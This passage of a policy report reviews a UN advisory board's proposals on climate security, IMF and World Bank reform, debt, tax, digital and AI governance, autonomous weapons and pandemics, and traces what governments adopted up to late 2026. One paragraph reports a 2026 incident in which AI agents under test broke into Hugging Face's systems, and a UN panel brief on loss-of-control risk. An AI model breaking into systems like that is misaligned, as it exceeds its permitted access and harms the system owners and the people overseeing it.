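The Board also wanted the Summit of the Future to declare that environmental damage poses a grave risk to global security. Drought, crop failure and forced migration can worsen conflicts, so the Board asked for climate risks to become an explicit part of UN peacebuilding, and for more debate in the General Assembly and the Security Council. Treating climate as a security issue matters because the Council, unlike a climate summit, can make decisions that bind every UN member. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have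 made climate a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. India also voted against it, arguing that the subject belonged in the climate convention, where every country has a say. The Board partly addressed these obstacles by taking the issue to the Assembly, where no state has a veto, but governments did not include the declaration it wanted in the Pact for the Future.

### The financing gap and the development banks

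The Sustainable Development Goals are 17 goals, such as ending poverty and hunger, that governments set for 2030. The Board estimates that before COVID-19 the world was spending $2.5 trillion a year too little to meet them, and that the gap later grew to between $3.9 trillion and $7 trillion, a range that combines different estimates. Aid could not close even the smaller gap, since it would total roughly $400 billion a year if every rich donor gave the long-promised 0.7 per cent of national income.

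The Board therefore turned to the multilateral development banks. These banks take capital from governments, borrow several times as much on the bond markets and lend it on better terms than most poor countries could get on their own. The World Bank's goals were to reduce poverty and share prosperity. The Board wanted to add global public goods such as clean energy and protection against pandemics, and asked shareholders for regular capital increases. It also wanted the banks to take on some of the risk of private projects, provided the public shared in the rewards.

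The extra capital matters as much as the broader mandate, because without it the World Bank would spread the same money over more purposes, and the poorest countries could lose out. In October 2023 the Bank adopted a new mission of ending poverty "on a livable planet". Its president, Ajay Banga, said in October 2026 that it had more than tripled the private capital it mobilised in the latest financial year, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). But the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, now wants it to have a narrower role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that same month for an end to the ban on financing gas extraction, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

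### Reserves for countries in crisis

A country in a financial crisis often runs short of foreign currency. It can spend its own reserves, borrow from a friendly country's central bank or turn to the IMF. The Board points out that only the IMF is open to all countries, yet it provides a small part of the total funding available from these sources. The Board wants the IMF to set up a currency-swap facility with the major central banks and agree in advance on the conditions for using it, so that money arrives quickly.

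The IMF can also create reserves in the form of special drawing rights (SDRs), which members can exchange for major currencies. It allocates them in proportion to quotas, the sums that members contribute, which broadly follow the size of their economies. When the IMF allocated about $650 billion in 2021, the United States received around $113 billion and all of Africa about $33 billion. The Board wants the IMF to allocate SDRs every year and to change its rules to allow "selective" allocations only to countries with weak external finances. Under such a rule, Africa could have received its $33 billion in 2021 without the IMF creating more than $600 billion for other members.

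That change requires 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block it. The Board supported the more modest idea of using SDRs to strengthen the development banks, which can lend out several times what they receive. In May 2024 the IMF allowed members to do this, up to a limit of SDR 15 billion.

### Votes at the IMF

Each IMF member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member. The Board wants to double basic votes from about 5.5 to 11 per cent of the total. Quota votes now make up the other 94.5 per cent, and the United States has 17.4 per cent of those, or about 16.5 per cent of all votes. Doubling basic votes would reduce quota votes to 89 per cent of the total and the US share to about 15.5 per cent.

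The IMF's smallest members would almost double their votes, but each starts with only about 0.03 per cent of the total. The United States would keep its veto over decisions that need 85 per cent of the votes, because it would still hold more than 15 per cent. It would lose that veto only if basic votes exceeded 14 per cent of the total. The Board also asks for basic votes to rise automatically in step with quotas, but the IMF's rules have guaranteed this since 2011.

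In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, which would leave members' shares unchanged. In July 2026 or later, the IMF still listed the US quota at its pre-increase figure of SDR 82,994.2 million.

The Board would also require a double majority for major decisions. The IMF already requires one to amend its founding agreement, with thresholds of 85 per cent of the voting power and 60 per cent of the members. If 70 of 191 countries supported a proposal and held 70 per cent of the votes, it would pass under an ordinary weighted majority but fail if it also needed half the members. This protects smaller countries, and the Board hopes it would push large shareholders to bargain with them. But 150 small countries with 30 per cent of the votes still could not pass anything. The second requirement would also make decisions easier to block, a problem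 the Board itself often criticizes.

Other changes have been smaller. Sub-Saharan Africa has had a third seat on the IMF's 25-seat executive board since November 2024. This gives African governments another voice in discussions but no more votes, because each director casts the votes of the countries in their group. The Advisory Board also wanted the World Bank and the IMF to choose their leaders through open competition, with search committees and public hearings, ending the custom that an American runs the Bank and a European runs the IMF. Banga, an American, was the only nominee for the World Bank in 2023, and Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian, was the only nominee when the IMF gave her a second term in 2024. In the Pact, governments asked for "even more urgent and ambitious action" on financial reform, as the Third World Network noted, and promised developing countries a greater say.

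### Debt and tax

When a government cannot repay its debts, each creditor would prefer the others to take the losses. Suppose a country owes $10 billion but can pay only $6 billion. Creditors holding $9 billion agree to accept 60 cents on the dollar, or $5.4 billion. If a fund holding the other $1 billion sues for full repayment and wins, the country must pay $6.4 billion, more than it has. Everyone is slower to settle because they fear such holdouts.

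The Board wants a creditors' committee within four to six weeks of a request and a settlement within three months, with all repayments suspended in the meantime. Clauses in new contracts would let a large majority of creditors bind the rest, and laws in Britain and the United States, where most such contracts are made, would restrain holdouts. The Board also wants to open the G20's debt process, the Common Framework, to middle-income countries. The three-month deadline is very ambitious, given that Zambia defaulted in 2020 and did not complete its deal with bondholders until June 2024.

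In the Pact, governments agreed to a review of the sovereign debt system. They went a little further in mid-2025 at a UN conference in Seville, where they backed a forum for borrowing countries and a UN process to look at gaps in the system. The United States had pulled out of the negotiations about two weeks earlier.

Governments went further on tax than the Board recommended. The Board wanted more countries to participate in existing tax forums and faster work on the forums' plan to tax multinationals. Most of these forums are linked to the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. The Board also warned that too many forums would strain small countries. But in November 2023 the General Assembly voted by 125 to 48 to start work on a UN tax convention, though most rich countries voted against it. Negotiators aim to finish in 2027. The United States withdrew from the talks in February 2025,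 so the convention may not reach many of the largest companies. According to the United Nations, the Pact also includes a commitment to explore a global minimum tax on very wealthy people.

### The United States withdraws

President Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization on his first day back in office in January 2025, and both exits took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The 66 include the UN climate convention; the Peacebuilding Commission, which the Board wanted to strengthen; and the UN University, whose Centre drafted the Board's report.

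He has not left the IMF or the World Bank, where US voting power reflects the size of the American economy. In October 2026, Bessent affirmed support for a strong IMF funded by quotas, but said it already had enough resources. The United States can therefore still block the Board's largest financial reforms. The Board's environmental plans have lost the country that would have contributed the most money. By Rajan's figures, the carbon fund would fall about $36 billion short each year.

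## Data, artificial intelligence and emerging risks

The fourth shift covers digital technology and data, and the sixth covers risks that cross borders, including AI, pandemics and organised crime. Few international institutions dealt with AI in 2023, so governments could create new ones without taking power from existing ones. They have since set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, but neither can make rules. Autonomous weapons are the one area where governments have discussed rules for years, and Russia and the United States again held back those talks in November 2026.

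### A commission for digital technology

The Board's main digital proposal is a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization. *Digital and Data Governance* (2023), the version of this chapter that the Board sent to a UN expert group, blames slow cooperation on the subject's complexity and political sensitivity. Many forums discuss digital policy, but none sets the agenda or coordinates the others.

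The Board wants the Commission to work on human rights in the digital age, data governance and fair access to digital technology, and to assess the evidence. To assess the evidence, the Commission would publish regular reports on what researchers know about digital development and on how to define and measure digital harms. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

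Governments, companies and civil society would all belong to the Commission. The Board notes that in some existing forums civil society works on digital rights but has no authority to implement them, while in others governments lag behind the technology. The Commission would build on the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all these groups, and might absorb it. A mixed task force would write the Commission's terms of reference, including who decides what, in time for a UN digital forum in 2025.

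The Board cites as a precedent the Commission on the Status of Women, which helped to put equality between women and men into the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and built support for the main treaty on discrimination against women. This is good evidence that a UN commission can shape norms over decades, but all 45 members of that commission are governments, so its record does not show whether a commission that includes companies could do the same. The Board left the division of power, the hardest part of the design, to the task force.

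Governments never created the Commission. They did not mention it in the Global Digital Compact, so the task force had no mandate to start work. Guterres had suggested a different body, an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which governments did not adopt either. One likely reason is that many governments and internet organisations wanted to protect the Internet Governance Forum, which the General Assembly made permanent in December 2025. The Board's proposal for a new body is also hard to reconcile with its insistence that it did not want to add an institution to a "cluttered landscape".

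### Data and digital harms

The Global Digital Compact has five objectives: closing digital divides, widening access to the digital economy, keeping the online world safe and open, governing data, and governing AI. Governments promised, for example, to connect every school to the internet and to refrain from internet shutdowns. Companies and civil society groups can endorse the Compact, but doing so creates no legal obligation. The General Assembly will review progress in the session that begins in September 2027.

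The Board wanted this text to launch an "International Decade for Data". A group from governments, companies and civil society would draft principles for a Global Data Compact, which governments would adopt before the end of 2030. The principles would give people and businesses more control over data about them, balance privacy against access, and help governments share data with the UN. The Data Compact would be non-binding, like the 2018 migration compact the Board modelled it on, but it might later become the basis for a treaty. Even a non-binding text can meet resistance, as when the United States, Hungary and three other countries voted against the migration compact.

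Governments did not announce the decade or the Data Compact, but they asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to form a working group on data governance, with members from outside government. The group has to report by September 2027 and may recommend fundamental principles. If it does, governments could still meet the Board's 2030 deadline with an agreement under another name.

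The Board also proposed a "data impact hub" for emergencies. Companies and public bodies would commit in advance to sharing certain data under agreed safeguards. A phone company, for instance, might agree to provide anonymised figures on people's movements during an epidemic, so that the UN could use them at once instead of spending weeks negotiating over privacy. In the Global Digital Compact, governments supported open data systems for disaster warnings and crisis response, but they did not set up the hub or a system of advance commitments.

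A related proposal would protect research inside the UN, the World Bank and the IMF from political pressure. Their governing boards would adopt a policy of respecting impartial research and funding it adequately. The World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings illustrate the need for this protection. The Bank ended them in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered some countries' data under pressure from senior officials.

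The Board asked governments to consider widening the mandates of international courts to cover digital harms such as state disinformation campaigns, interference with another country's networks and long internet shutdowns. It named two courts, but neither could easily take on this work. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for four kinds of crime, and a new crime would bind only the members that accepted it. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have consented, so a company or a group of hackers cannot be a party.

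Governments have not widened either mandate. The criminal court's prosecutors instead published a policy in 2025 on how people can commit the existing crimes by digital means. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, which leaves prosecution to national courts. The Board's more modest suggestion, training judges in developing countries to handle digital cases, therefore looks more useful.

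### The Board's plan for AI

The Board wrote that the unregulated growth of transformative AI poses "massive – even existential – risks", and it found five faults in existing governance. Governance differs between regions, poorer countries have little say, and rules develop too slowly to keep up with companies. States and armed groups may misuse technology that has both civilian and military uses. People working on development or climate also often ignore what new technologies mean for peace and security.

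The Board's proposals on AI were more cautious than its account of the risks. It asked the Summit of the Future to agree on a timeline for a "global architecture" covering the design, development and use of AI. Governments, companies and civil society would hold dialogues to produce common definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global risks. The dialogues would start from existing technical standards and the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's 193 members adopted in 2021. A scientific advisory board to the Secretary-General, which Guterres had proposed and later created, would report regularly on how AI was changing. A fund might pay for research on existential risks. The Board gave no date for completing the architecture, although it had set a detailed timetable for fossil fuels.

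In an endnote, the Board mentions, but does not endorse, a proposal by a student at United World College South East Asia for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency could eventually oversee and monitor AI norms.

The AI plan depended heavily on the digital Commission, the only body that would host the dialogues, receive the scientific reports and act on the evidence.

### What governments created instead

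In May 2023, a month after the Board published its report, Guterres issued a policy brief that suggested a high-level advisory body on AI, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. In October he appointed 39 people to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, none of whom were members of the similarly named Board. The AI body's September 2024 recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a fund to help poorer countries use AI. It considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one at that stage.

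Governments committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. Between them they took over parts of the role the Board had planned for its Commission:

| | The Board's Commission | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, companies and civil society | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Governments, with companies and civil society taking part |
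| Work on AI | Develop standards and assess evidence | Review existing research | Discuss policy |
| Main product | Standards and assessment reports | A yearly report and shorter briefs | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Military uses | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The biggest loss is the work on standards. The panel may describe a risk, and governments may discuss it at the Dialogue, but neither body has the job of writing a standard in response. The exclusion of military uses is also odd, because at the start of the process Guterres had warned in the UN policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* that states were competing for military advantage through technology and that the risks of escalation and accidents were growing. The exclusion probably made agreement easier, because military powers were unlikely to invite a UN panel to study their weapons.

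The AI panel also differs from the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard to disown but gives objectors influence over the wording. They appoint the AI panel's members but do not approve its text. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Without line-by-line approval, the AI panel has less political backing than the IPCC but can work much faster.

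The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Board had wanted this kind of majority decision. It worked here because experts can review research without American consent, but setting standards for American companies without that consent would be much harder.

### The scientific panel's first year

The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security, human rights and children, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio said, much as the Board had warned three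 years earlier, that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The panel noted that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, a problem that affects its own work. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity grows by a factor of three to eight between yearly reports.

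The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first short brief on 21 September 2026. It dealt with an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions for humans losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents.

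In 2023, the Board asked governments to include AI in their definition of collective security. The panel later suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it cannot require companies to report incidents or change how they test their systems.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, even though its preliminary report traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. He worries that governments will copy the definition into their policies. The Board was clearer about human responsibility, since it wanted standards for the people involved, including developers, funders and regulators.

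### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The law of armed conflict already applies to them, and the Board saw broad agreement that humans should stay in control. But talks on formal rules had stalled in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where 128 states decide by consensus.

The Board suggested that the Summit of the Future set a deadline for draft rules. If the convention's members missed it, the General Assembly would take over. This is one of the Board's better designs, because a state that dislikes the rules currently gains by delaying but would then lose its veto, since the Assembly can vote. In the Pact for the Future, governments promised to pursue the talks urgently but set no deadline.

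In 2023, the convention's members asked an expert group to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text", which the group revised from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

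Pressure grew before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

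Diplomats in Geneva could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Supporters kept weakening their text to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced the treaty with "an instrument" that had binding and non-binding parts, and by two in the morning the text left open whether the instrument would be binding at all. Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 the text contained neither, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

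A two-thirds majority of the convention's members is 86 states. If enough of the 98 states are members, they could have started negotiations under the qualified majority that the Board favours. They can still start them in the General Assembly, which held consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025. But a vote would not make Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty, just as neither has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

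### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

The Board also asked governments to consider a global ban on launching nuclear weapons without human control. Some nuclear states had already made that commitment for themselves, but governments did not adopt a ban in the Pact for the Future. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

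Trump and Xi appear to have reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent described it on television the next day, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He first said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, then that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. Both versions would cover a nuclear launch, but the second is much narrower because it would allow an autonomous drone to choose a target during a battle that people had begun.

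The word "involved" is also weak. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It would also be hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect the software that controls them.

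Two other agreements may give the countries somewhere to discuss these questions. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen, China, the United States and Russia also announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps for managing those risks. Less than two days later, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva finished weakening the text on autonomous weapons.

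### Pandemics, biological weapons and organised crime

The Board proposed a pandemic council of heads of state and government. It would have no formal authority, but its members could quickly bring together health officials, lenders and regional bodies. The idea came from earlier reviews, including one of the COVID-19 response that Johnson Sirleaf had co-chaired. An independent expert body, modelled on the IPCC and with protected funding, would publicly assess whether countries kept their promises to prepare.

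The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025 without the United States, created neither body. Governments agreed to cooperate on preventing outbreaks and on sharing vaccines and other products more fairly. The agreement cannot take effect until governments agree on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits, and 60 countries ratify the agreement.

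The Board made two further proposals on biological risks. Governments and companies would adopt common standards for handling dangerous biological materials, building on an existing international standard for laboratories. Scientists would regularly review new technology for members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who had agreed in 2022 to develop a system for such reviews. The members came close to setting it up in December 2024 but could not reach consensus.

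The Board wanted a single global strategy on organised crime, with shared priorities and benchmarks, but in the Pact for the Future governments promised only closer cooperation.
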